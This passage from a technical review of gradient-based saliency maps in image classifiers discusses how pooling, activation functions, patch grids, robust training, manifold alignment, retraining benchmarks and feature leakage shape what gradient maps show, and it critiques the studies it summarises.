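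To test this, they replaced the top-left 10 by 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. Test accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps were nonzero in the corner, although it contained no information about the label. The corner also could not help cancel noise elsewhere, unlike the uninformative pixel in the two-pixel example.

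But Kim and colleagues put the same random patch in the corner of every image before measuring the gradient there. Because the patch never changed, training did not penalize the network for responding to changes in it. The filters it learned from the rest of the image also run over the corner, so some response there is almost inevitable. A different random patch for each image would be a harder test, because responding to it would then add noise to the logits during training.

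In their other experiment, Kim and colleagues used 100 correctly classified images in which they had marked the object by hand or by some similar means. They erased hidden-layer activations in random order, either on the object or in the background, and measured the gap between the correct logit and the next highest. Erasing the object's activations reduced the gap more than erasing the background's. Yet in pictures of the hidden layers, background features passed through about as often as object features, though they judged this by eye and left measuring it to later work.

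They also traced the gradient through Inception v4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The gradient over plain backgrounds was small in the later layers but grew towards the input. They attribute this to repeated multiplication. Downsampling could add to the effect, and comparing networks with max-pooling and average pooling would help separate the two causes.

Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at units where the activation times the gradient is below a threshold, then multiplies the result by the image. They tested it by keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and retraining, where a lower score is better. The plain gradient scored 0.446, no better than a random ranking at 0.444, and RectGrad scored 0.338. Multiplying the plain gradient by the image lowered its score to 0.418, so some of RectGrad's advantage may come from that step. Blocking background units also changes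 only the map, not how the network processes the background.

### Functions that change quickly

Even without pooling, taking a derivative exaggerates fast variation in a function. As with the small, fast sine wave of Srinivas and Fleuret, a ripple of frequency m in one pixel's brightness contributes to the map in proportion to m. SmoothGrad's averaging over noise of standard deviation σ multiplies that contribution by exp(−σ²m²/2). The combined factor

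m exp(−σ²m²/2)

is largest at m = 1/σ. Each noise level therefore emphasises ripples of a different speed. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse many methods in this way and prove that a version of SmoothGrad with squared gradients can contradict itself when the noise level changes.

These frequencies describe how the output varies with a pixel's brightness, while the ones FORGrad removes describe variation across the picture. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that when neighbouring pixels have similar values, sharp changes in the function produce fine detail in the map. Roughly, if the derivative changes quickly with brightness, two neighbouring pixels of almost equal brightness can have very different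 derivatives. Their proof relies on an idealised description of networks and treats the image as continuous.

They tested the prediction by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, in otherwise identical convolutional networks. On ten ImageNet classes, the average frequency in the plain gradient map fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.286 for the ReLU network. They stopped training at 60% accuracy to keep the networks comparable, but with longer training the smoother ones were less accurate. In further comparisons, batch normalisation added much more fine detail, while depth had little effect. So pooling isn't the only part of an architecture that produces speckle.

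Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that fine detail reflects the network's reliance on high frequencies and isn't mere noise, and that smoothing opens an *explanation gap* between the map and the network. They are partly right, because the plain gradient describes exactly how the network responds to very small changes. But the maps of an untrained network, which hasn't learned to rely on anything, have much of the same fine detail. So the speckle can accurately describe the network's sensitivity without showing what the network learned about birds.

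### Patch grids in vision transformers

A *vision transformer* has no max-pooling, but its first step resembles a convolution with a very large stride. It cuts the image into separate patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and applies the same matrix E to each. If g_p is the gradient that reaches the output for patch p, the gradient for the pixels in that patch is

Eᵀ g_p

Every patch of the map is therefore a mixture of the same patterns, the rows of E, and nothing smooths the joins between patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compares a vision transformer with two ResNets and reports a visible patch structure in the transformer's gradient-based maps, which show which pixels affect the influence of a training image on a prediction. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) finds a similar pattern in transformers' sensitivity to pixel changes, measured independently of the content of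 any particular image, and suggests that the shared weights cause it.

A grid of 16-pixel patches repeats 14 times across a 224-pixel image, while the finest possible pattern repeats 112 times. A low-pass filter that removed the patch grid would therefore also remove much of the object's detail. This may be one reason FORGrad did little for the plain gradient of ViT, though Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small gain to the absence of max-pooling and to smoother gradients. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead shifts the grid's starting point several times and averages the aligned predictions. The gradient of this average would be less tied to one grid, but it would be the gradient of the averaged model rather than the original.

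Other transformers produce different textures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows. The texture lines up with the windows, though this was observed in example maps and not measured. Swin's Grad-CAM maps also show large square blocks, which come from enlarging a 7 by 7 grid by a factor of 32. Grad-CAM produces this grid by weighting the last layer's features by their gradients.

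### The coarse part of the map

These patterns cannot explain why a gradient map traces a bird. If a photograph moves by 32 pixels, every grid inside ResNet-50 moves by a whole number of positions, so the gradient map moves with the photograph, apart from effects at the borders. Any pattern that the architecture adds regardless of the image must therefore repeat every 32 pixels. Max-pooling does depend on the image, but it only selects positions within a window, so the broad location of the gradient has to come from elsewhere in the network.

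That location is informative. As a control, Muzellec and colleagues scored smooth blobs at random positions. These had a faithfulness of −0.02, compared with 0.19 for the unfiltered gradient, so smoothness alone doesn't produce a good score. As in the localisation competition, a blob fixed at the centre would have been a stronger control.

The erasing experiment by Kim and colleagues may help explain why the coarse part falls on the object. The classifier's preference for the correct class depended more on activations over the object than on those over the background, as the explanation based on the shape of the evidence predicts. But erasing activations is a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes, so the experiment and the gradient may disagree for some images.

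## Robust training and gradients that lie along the data

Pooling and strides add speckle to gradient maps, but a network with both can still produce clean maps if it is trained to be robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the loss-gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the picture, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise.

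They compared the maps by eye and saw a large difference, although their choice of map probably makes ordinary networks look worse than they are. Leftover noise can dominate an ordinary network's loss-gradient on images it classifies confidently. They also drew signed derivatives, whereas Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and averaged over ten versions of each photograph.

*Randomised smoothing*, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its behaviour over random noise, has much the same effect on gradients as adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that following a smoothed network's gradient towards a target class produced features of that class, while following an ordinary network's gradient generally produced a grainy version of the original image.

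Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the term covers several observations: robust networks' maps highlight relevant features, their gradients can generate images, and SmoothGrad maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps. SmoothGrad doesn't change the network's weights, so smoothing alone must account for part of the effect.

### Weak evidence and distant boundaries

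Tsipras and colleagues explain what robust training changes using an invented dataset. Each image has a label of +1 or −1. The first pixel equals the label in 95% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each of the other d pixels equals the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, none of these pixels reveals much, but together they are almost always right. The log-odds of the best possible classifier are

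2.94 x₁ + 0.08 (x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₁)

An attack that shifts every pixel by 0.08 against the label hardly affects the first term, but it changes the second from an average of 32 in favour of the correct label to 32 against it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on these images classifies at most 19% of them correctly under this attack. They also prove that adversarial training makes a linear classifier 95% accurate with or without the attack, the same accuracy as using the first pixel alone.

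The best classifier's gradient map is one bright pixel on a faint, even background. If a random subset of the weak pixels were brighter for class +1 and the rest were darker, the background would look like speckle. Adversarial training would remove this speckle even though all of it is real evidence about the class. A clean map from a robust network therefore doesn't show that the speckle in an ordinary network's map was meaningless.

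Robustness and the look of the gradient are also linked geometrically. A linear classifier with log-odds w·x has its decision boundary at a distance of |w·x|/‖w‖ from the image x. This distance is also the length of the image's projection onto the gradient w, so among images of equal length, those further from the boundary are better aligned with the gradient. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) develops this link between alignment and distance.

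For the two-pixel images with shared noise, the best classifier's boundary is 0.74 away from the class mean (1, 0). A classifier that uses only pixel 1 has its boundary 1 away, and its gradient points exactly along the class mean, but it is much less accurate. In a deep network, the link between distance to the boundary and alignment with the image is looser, because the linear function that approximates the network differs from image to image and has its own constant term. Alignment is also an odd standard for a good map, since a gradient that matched the whole photograph would include the background.

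### Measuring the part along the surface

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, replaced the comparison with the image by a comparison with the data manifold. At each point, the *tangent space* contains the directions that run along the surface. If P is the projection onto this space and g is the gradient, their measure is

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

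Dividing the length of the gradient's component along the data surface by the gradient's full length gives 1 for a gradient that runs entirely along the surface and 0 for one perpendicular to it. A random direction gives about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the surface and d is the number of pixel values in an image.

The true surface of natural images is unknown, so the experiments used generated images whose surface is known. An autoencoder trained on MNIST produced new digits from ten latent numbers. Each new image has 1,024 pixels and lies exactly on a ten-dimensional surface, whose tangent space can be computed from the decoder's derivatives. For photographs and medical scans, the experiments used an autoencoder's reconstructions of real images instead.

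The table gives their results for the generated digits. The last column is the square of the average, which only approximates the average share of the squared length.

| Map | Share of length in the tangent space | Approximate share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 1% |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.31 | 10% |
| Ordinary gradient times the image | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

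The ordinary gradient is clearly related to the surface, but about nine-tenths of its squared length points off it. This fits a map with both structure and speckle. The relation was weaker on CIFAR-10. In one part of a user study, the average share of the ordinary gradients along the surface was 0.27, compared with about 0.2 for a random direction.

In that study, Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of maps without telling them about manifolds. On CIFAR-10, people judged that the gradient times the image highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 comparisons and worse in 36. On the digits, they compared the tangent and perpendicular parts of the same map. They chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the perpendicular part.

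Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, so the last result is partly automatic. In a more informative test, people compared pairs of randomly chosen maps of the same digit. They preferred the map with the larger tangent share 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average shares were only 0.38 and 0.32.

### How alignment changes during training

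Bordt and colleagues also tracked the tangent share during training on the digits. It started at the random level, which fits the noisy maps of untrained networks. It rose quickly in the first steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. At least in this network, ordinary training is enough to create structured gradients but later makes them noisier. One possible reason is that the last gains in training loss come from details of individual images, and the network can use any direction that distinguishes those images.

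They repeated the training with random labels and concluded that the network still learned some properties of the surface. This test measures a kind of structure directly, whereas the shuffled-label test by Adebayo and colleagues measured only how much the maps changed. The result can't come from class evidence, but it could come from memorised labels or traces of the training images in the weights. The test used only one dataset of generated digits, so the result may not hold for photographs.

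High accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues construct data along a closed curve, with a label that depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. The curve runs along that coordinate for about half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. A two-layer network with the largest possible margin between the classes makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first coordinate. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space for nearly half of the data and is perpendicular to it for nearly half. Because a wide margin is a form of robustness, the example also shows that a robust network's gradients can fail to align with the data.

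### Why the two definitions coincide

Srinivas and colleagues define robustness separately for changes along the surface and changes off it. Let u be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every pixel, and let u_off be its part perpendicular to the tangent space. A model f is *off-manifold robust* to degree ρ₁ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

A small ρ₁ means that the off-surface part of the noise causes little of the change in the output. They define *on-manifold gradient alignment* to degree ρ₂ by

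‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂

where g is the input-gradient of f at x. A small ρ₂ means that little of the gradient points off the surface.

For small noise, the two ratios are equal. Noise u changes the output by approximately g·u, and the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖² because the noise has the same variance in every direction. For off-surface noise, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface contributes, so the average is σ²‖g − Pg‖². Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves the second definition. With larger noise, the result also depends on the curvature of the model and of the surface.

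If r is the tangent share measured by Bordt and colleagues, the off-surface ratio is 1 − r². This ratio is about 0.90 for the ordinary digit network and 0.54 for the robust one, so even the robust network's gradient is slightly more off the surface than on it.

Off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients are the same property when the noise is small, so the first can't explain the second on its own. We still have to explain why training produces either one. Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments, one about the best possible classifier and one about the training penalty.

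### The best classifier and the signal manifold

The first argument is the theorem that the best classifier's gradients lie on the *signal manifold*, the part of the data that carries information about the label. Srinivas and colleagues separate signal from distractor with a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while leaving the rest statistically independent of the label. They then write the log-probability gradient of the best classifier as

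∇ log p(i|x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

Each term on the right is a score, and every score is assumed to be tangent to the data manifold, so their sum must be tangent too. In the distractor pixels, the scores of all classes are assumed to be equal, so they cancel because the class probabilities add up to 1.

The cancellation can fail when a distractor pixel helps to remove noise from a signal pixel, as in the two-pixel images with shared noise. The claim about tangents can fail too. Suppose two-pixel images of class 1 lie on the line v = 1 and those of class 2 on the line v = −1, where v is the brightness of the second pixel. Within each class only the first pixel varies, and it varies in the same way in both, so the tangent direction is (1, 0) everywhere. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 blurs both lines, the difference between the two scores is (0, 8). The best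 classifier's gradient is then perpendicular to the lines, because moving from one class to the other means leaving the line.

The extended paper by Bordt and colleagues gives a condition under which this step holds. If all classes share one surface and their densities fall off around it in the same way, the fall-off cancels in the ratio of two classes' densities, so the gradient of the log-ratio is tangent to the surface. It is unclear whether photographs of birds and minivans share a surface in this sense. If they don't, a classifier must be somewhat sensitive to directions that leave the surface.

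Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that a large set of varied classes may have no distractor, because backgrounds carry information about the class too. Under the theorem, the best classifier's gradient could then cover the entire photograph. They still hypothesize that people see gradients as aligned if and only if the gradients lie on the signal manifold.

### Why an even penalty has an uneven effect

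The second argument concerns gradient-norm regularisation, which treats all directions equally. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of its squared on-surface and off-surface parts, so the training objective becomes

[ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖g_on‖²] + λ‖g_off‖²

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. Training images lie on the surface, so reducing g_on competes with the loss, while reducing g_off doesn't.

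The effect appears in a linear model with two training images, (1, 1) labelled +1 and (−1, −1) labelled −1. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the best weight along the diagonal is √2/(2 + λ), and the best weight perpendicular to it is zero for any positive λ. Setting the penalty λ to 0.1 removes the perpendicular weight but shrinks the diagonal one by only 5%. At λ = 2, the diagonal weight is half its unpenalized value. If training stops before it converges, some of the perpendicular weight remains, so the off-surface part can also shrink gradually as λ grows.

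The argument assumes that a model can change its off-surface response without changing its on-surface response. This is easy in the linear example but may not be in a deep network, where the same filters affect both responses. For the two parallel lines, a zero off-surface gradient at the training images would require a function that is flat around each line and jumps somewhere in between. A flexible network can approximate such a function, but a smooth or simple one can't. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and they support the claim mainly with experiments.

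### Three regimes on CIFAR-10

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different robustness objectives, each at many strengths, and repeated the runs with ten random seeds. Besides the gradient-norm penalty, they used

- a *smoothness penalty* on the squared change in output when noise is added,
- randomised smoothing, which here means training on noisy images, and
- adversarial training with a limit on the total length of the change.

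An autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions estimated the tangent space at each image. Robustness was measured by how far the outputs moved when random noise was added to the image, after projecting the noise onto either the tangent space or the directions perpendicular to it. The look of the gradients was measured by their LPIPS similarity to the score from a diffusion model.

The objectives gave similar curves, which Srinivas and colleagues divide into three regimes.

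| Regime | Response to noise | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Stronger off the surface than on it at first; the off-surface response falls as regularisation grows | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weaker off the surface than on it; the on-surface response has hardly changed | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak in both | Falls sharply | Falling |

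The results are presented as curves, with no numerical thresholds between the regimes. Off-surface sensitivity disappears first, with little loss of accuracy, and accuracy falls later as on-surface sensitivity disappears too. This order matches the penalty argument well.

The pattern also held partly on larger images. Similarity to the score rose with robustness for adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and for networks trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. But excessively robust networks trained on the small pictures had lower accuracy and lower similarity. For the full-sized photographs, the score was estimated by shrinking each one to 64 by 64 pixels, so that comparison can't test fine detail.

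In a further experiment, each image contained an MNIST digit as the signal and the letter "A" as a distractor, placed above or below the digit at random. Adding noise to the letter affected an ordinary ResNet-18 less than adding noise to the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robustly trained one. So even without a robustness term, the ordinary network had learned to respond less to the uninformative object. But the letter had the same shape in every image and could still reveal where the digit was, so it is an easier distractor than a varied natural background.

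### What this leaves unexplained in ordinary networks

Ordinary classifiers fall in the first regime, where the networks responded more to off-surface noise than to on-surface noise. The loss of off-surface sensitivity therefore can't explain their structured maps as it does those of robust networks. The off-surface sensitivity that ordinary training has not removed fits the speckle in their maps better than the structure.

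This result also seems to conflict with Bordt and colleagues' finding that ordinary gradients on CIFAR-10 lie along the surface more than random directions do. If the two kinds of noise are small and equal in length, a stronger response to off-surface noise means that the gradient's tangent share is below the random level of 0.20. The training images could explain the conflict. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on reconstructed images, which contain only what their autoencoder can reproduce. A classifier trained on the original photographs may use fine detail that a 128-dimensional surface leaves out, and the measurement would then count that real image content as off-surface. The noise may also have been too large for the gradient to predict the response.

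A network can be relatively robust off the surface and still have a gradient that is mostly speckle. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, which give 128 on-surface directions and 2,944 off-surface ones. At the crossing point between the first two regimes, where noise of equal length has the same effect in both sets of directions, about 96% of the gradient's squared length points off the surface. For half of it to lie on the surface, the off-surface response must fall to about a fifth of the on-surface response.

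Using the score as a standard of comparison raises another problem. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to compare gradients with those of the best classifier, and used the score as a substitute because they reasoned that it lies on the same surface as the best classifier's gradients. But the implicit density explanation predicts similarity to the score, so the measure is partly biased towards that explanation. The score can also point the opposite way to the best classifier's gradient, as it did for one of the two-pixel images with shared noise. A high similarity therefore doesn't show that a network is close to the best classifier.

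Bordt and colleagues add that, for images slightly off the surface, the score can consist mostly of a pull back towards it, which is the same for every class. They suggest using the gradient of log(p(x|y)/p(x)) instead. By Bayes' rule this equals the log-probability gradient, so both sides of the comparison would measure the same quantity. The denoiser used for the diffusion estimate is also designed to remove noise, so it will probably remove some fine detail from a clean photograph. The difference between its input and output then resembles the photograph's edges, so some of the measured similarity could be similarity to an edge map.

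The choice of gradients is also a problem. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit-gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score of all images. If the sum is unweighted, as their description suggests, it is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, which cross-entropy doesn't constrain. The shared part instead weights each class's gradient by its probability. They repeated the comparison using only the predicted class's gradient and a class-conditional diffusion model, and saw no qualitative difference, so the rise and fall probably don't depend on this choice.

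### Training the gradients to look right

If robustness and aligned gradients go together, training for one might produce the other. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have chosen gradients, without showing them any altered images. For each class i, they chose a target gradient t_i(x) and minimised

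cross-entropy + λ Σ_i [1 − cos(∇f_i(x), t_i(x))]

The cosine compares directions only, so this loss doesn't directly penalise the size of the gradient.

Their simplest targets point from the current image towards a representative of class i, such as a fixed training image, the class mean or the nearest image of that class. A more principled target subtracts a diffusion model's score for all images from its score for class i. This difference estimates ∇ log p(i|x), the class part. They computed it at a medium noise level because the two scores are almost identical at low noise, and at high noise their difference depends little on the particular image.

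The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One attack limits the total length of the change to 0.5, and the other limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of its range.

| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, limited length | Under attack, limited per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
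| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: difference of diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, limited length | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, limited per pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All the targets made the network far more robust but lowered its accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. Increasing λ made the network more robust and made its gradients look more meaningful. Adding the loss to TRADES in a larger network raised accuracy under the length-limited attack from 57.41% to 62.66%. Under the same attack, a vision transformer trained from scratch reached 61.02% with the diffusion targets, compared with 42.99% with adversarial training against that attack.

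The success of the crude targets makes it doubtful that perceptual alignment itself is responsible. An arrow from a photograph of a frog to a fixed photograph of a ship gives no information about which features of the frog would have to change. But such arrows vary smoothly with the image. If r_i is the representative of class i, the targets for classes i and j at an image x are r_i − x and r_j − x, and their difference, r_i − r_j, is the same for every image. A network that matched the targets in both length and direction would compare images with templates, and its log-odds would be linear in the pixels.

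The diffusion targets are smooth for a different reason, because they describe how a class's probability changes as a noisy image changes. In effect, Ganz and colleagues teach the network to copy the gradients of a classifier that works on noisy images. The result shows that robustness and smooth, class-related gradients go together, whichever one the network is trained for. To separate the effect of smoothness from that of alignment, one could train a network on targets that are equally smooth but look meaningless to people.

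### Sparse maps and the type of attack

Recent theory suggests that the structure of a robust network's map also depends on the attack it was trained to resist. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study why these maps are often dark except at a small number of pixels. If an attack can change every pixel by up to ε, it can change the output by about

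ε Σ_i |g_i|

To first order, an attack that can change each pixel by up to ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of its gradient g. An attack that can change the image by a total length of ε can raise it by ε‖g‖. A gradient of (3, 4) gives 7ε for the per-pixel attack and 5ε for the length-limited one, while (5, 0) gives 5ε for both. Training against per-pixel attacks therefore favours gradients concentrated in few pixels, and training against length-limited attacks doesn't.

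They prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They use a close variant of adversarial training with weight decay, and let the number of images and hidden units grow while both penalties shrink at matching rates. Training then produces a classifier that, among those with the lowest possible loss, minimises the average of Σ_i |g_i| plus a measure of the network's complexity.

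The experiments agree with the prediction. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, training against stronger per-pixel attacks gave sparser gradients. Even a small ε made the gradients sparser at nearly the same accuracy. Neither training against length-limited attacks nor weight decay made the gradients sparser on a measure that ignores their overall size.

The theory covers a different situation from that of Srinivas and colleagues, because it assumes that images have positive density everywhere in the region considered, which leaves no off-manifold directions. With cross-entropy, the selection step also matters little in the limit. The loss is strictly convex in the logit, so only one function can achieve the lowest average loss where the density is positive. The result is more informative for losses such as the absolute error, for which several functions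 can tie. The simple argument about the size of the attack doesn't depend on the limit, and it is probably the better explanation for practical networks.

Sparsity can't be the main reason that robust maps look meaningful, because Tsipras and colleagues found features of the target class in networks trained against either type of attack. In one respect, sparsity also makes gradients lie less along the data manifold, since changing a few isolated pixels rarely turns one natural photograph into another. Part of the clean look of maps from networks trained against per-pixel attacks may come from how the attack measures distance rather than from the data.

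## A dataset in which the informative pixels are known

A robust network's gradient map looks more meaningful than an ordinary network's, but its brightest pixels may not matter more for the classification. Shah and colleagues tested whether they do, first on four standard image datasets and then on artificial images whose informative pixels they knew in advance.

### DiffROAR on four datasets

DiffROAR is the accuracy of a network retrained on the top k% of pixel values, ranked by gradient size, minus the accuracy of one retrained on the bottom k%. Shah and colleagues used the gradient of the predicted class's logit, set the values outside the chosen k% to zero in both training and test images, and retrained the same architecture.

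A positive score means the values with large gradients are more useful to a new network than those with small gradients. ImageNet-10 in the table is a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Dense, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
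| Fashion-MNIST | Dense, two hidden layers | No better than a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

The negative scores are surprising because they mean that a new network learned more from the pixels with the *smallest* gradients. Three other convolutional networks did little better with ordinary training. At k = 20% on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. Stronger attacks during training gave higher scores on all four datasets. Using loss-gradients instead of logit-gradients, or different retraining settings, did not change the overall pattern.

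### Objections to retraining

Retraining tests handle redundant information poorly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced *ROAR*, warns that if accuracy doesn't drop when some pixels are removed, other pixels may hold the same information. Shah and colleagues give an extreme example, a dataset in which every pixel is positive for one class and negative for the other, so no ranking of the pixels can be better than any other.

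The mask can also reveal the label. If a map traces a digit and the test blanks those pixels, the hole still has the shape of the digit. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network can learn to infer the label from such masks. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD, a variant of the test that makes the mask harder to see by filling the gaps with noisy interpolation. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the zeros with random noise, but a patch of noise also has a visible outline.

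A more serious problem for DiffROAR is that retraining tests give blurry maps better scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tests this on photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each photograph was erased as randomly scattered pixels, and 28% when the erased half was one random rectangle. Neither mask contains information about the original network. Blurring a map also adds no information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

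Robust networks have smoother maps than ordinary ones, so mask shape may account for some of their advantage on DiffROAR and might help explain the negative scores. If the largest gradients cluster more than the smallest, the bottom k% gives the new network a sparse sample of the whole picture, while the top k% gives it a few fragments. Running DiffROAR on blurred maps from ordinary networks would show how much of the gap between the two kinds of network remains.

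Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a different distortion in ROAR. When the test removes the pixels with the most positive attributions first, it leaves those with strongly negative attributions, which can be highly informative about the class. They recommend ranking pixels by magnitude or keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. DiffROAR already does both. They also suggest fine-tuning only the last layer of the original network, which keeps the test closer to that network and was about 100 times faster in their setting.

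Despite these problems, retraining is useful. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the unfamiliar look of masked images. When Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining, the ordinary dense networks passed the test along with the robust ones, while the ordinary ResNets still failed. But retraining tests a new network instead of the original, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which the informative pixels are known.

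### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the label. The other, the *null block*, contains a square with two diagonals and looks the same in both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently relied on the digit. If large gradients marked the pixels that matter for the image shown, the null block should be dark in the gradient map. It was dark for the robust networks, but for the ordinary ones, both a dense network and a ResNet-18, the gradient highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The result was the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

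Shah and colleagues explain this as *feature leakage*. The null block of one image is where other images have their digit, so the network has learned to respond to digits there. Its gradient then shows how the logit would change if something more like a digit appeared there. Shah and colleagues describe the shapes that leak into the null block as digit-like. The map can correctly describe the network's sensitivity, but a viewer could easily conclude that the network relied on the null block.

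To test the explanation, they made BlockMNIST-Top, a version with the digit always at the top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. These networks relied on the digit's position, since their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, when the digit was at the bottom.

The control supports feature leakage, but fixing the digit's position also makes the square uninformative. When the position varies, the square marks where the digit is not, much as the letter in the MNIST images of Srinivas and colleagues could reveal the digit's position. An ordinary network might therefore use the square to determine which block contains the digit.

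An additional test by Shah and colleagues fits this possibility. *Occlusion*, which covers small patches and measures the change in the output, also highlighted the null block in the ordinary networks. So the output depends somewhat on the square, even though the predicted class rarely does. A better control would put the square in a third, fixed block and leave the unused digit position empty. Leakage would then highlight the empty position and not the square.

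Shah and colleagues also considered whether the random starting weights cause the misleading gradients. They found that the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before training and at least ten times as large. The starting weights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but they could still contribute. Training also changes the later layers, which would combine the remaining random first-layer weights in a new way and produce noise unrelated to the original noise.

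### Why a network would spread its gradient

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the data, which has no square to reveal the digit's position. Each input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal yu*, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u* is a fixed pattern. The last d/2 blocks never contain the signal, and every block contains a little noise.

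The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent converges in this limit, it reaches a *max-margin classifier*, which gives the largest possible output in favour of the correct label on its worst training image, for a fixed sum of squared weights. Shah and colleagues prove that, for one of the max-margin classifiers, the gradient at every image has the same nonzero length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in all the others, wherever the image's signal is.

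A case with ten single-pixel blocks and no noise shows why. One of the first five pixels is 1 or −1, matching the label, and all the other pixels are 0. If s is the sum of the first five pixels, the classifier in the proof is, up to scale,

f(x) = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s)

It gives 2 for every image labelled +1 and −2 for every image labelled −1. Since f depends only on s, its derivative is the same at all five pixels. A different classifier gives the same outputs but watches each pixel separately:

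f(x) = Σ_i [max(0, 3x_i − 1) − max(0, −3x_i − 1)]

The second classifier's derivative is 3 at the pixel that contains the signal and 0 everywhere else, which is the map most users of gradient maps would want. But this classifier needs ten units instead of two, and each unit helps with only one position and one label. For the same sum of squared weights, the first classifier's margin is more than six times as large. Ordinary training therefore favours units that respond to evidence in every position where it can occur.

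Adversarial training reverses this preference. If an attack lowers every pixel of an image labelled +1 by 0.35, the sum s falls from 1 to −0.75, so the first classifier outputs −1.5 and gets the label wrong. The second classifier gets 0.95 from the signal pixel and −0.05 from each of the other four, so it outputs 0.75 and still gets the label right. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units against attacks of this size, its gradient highlighted only the signal pixel.

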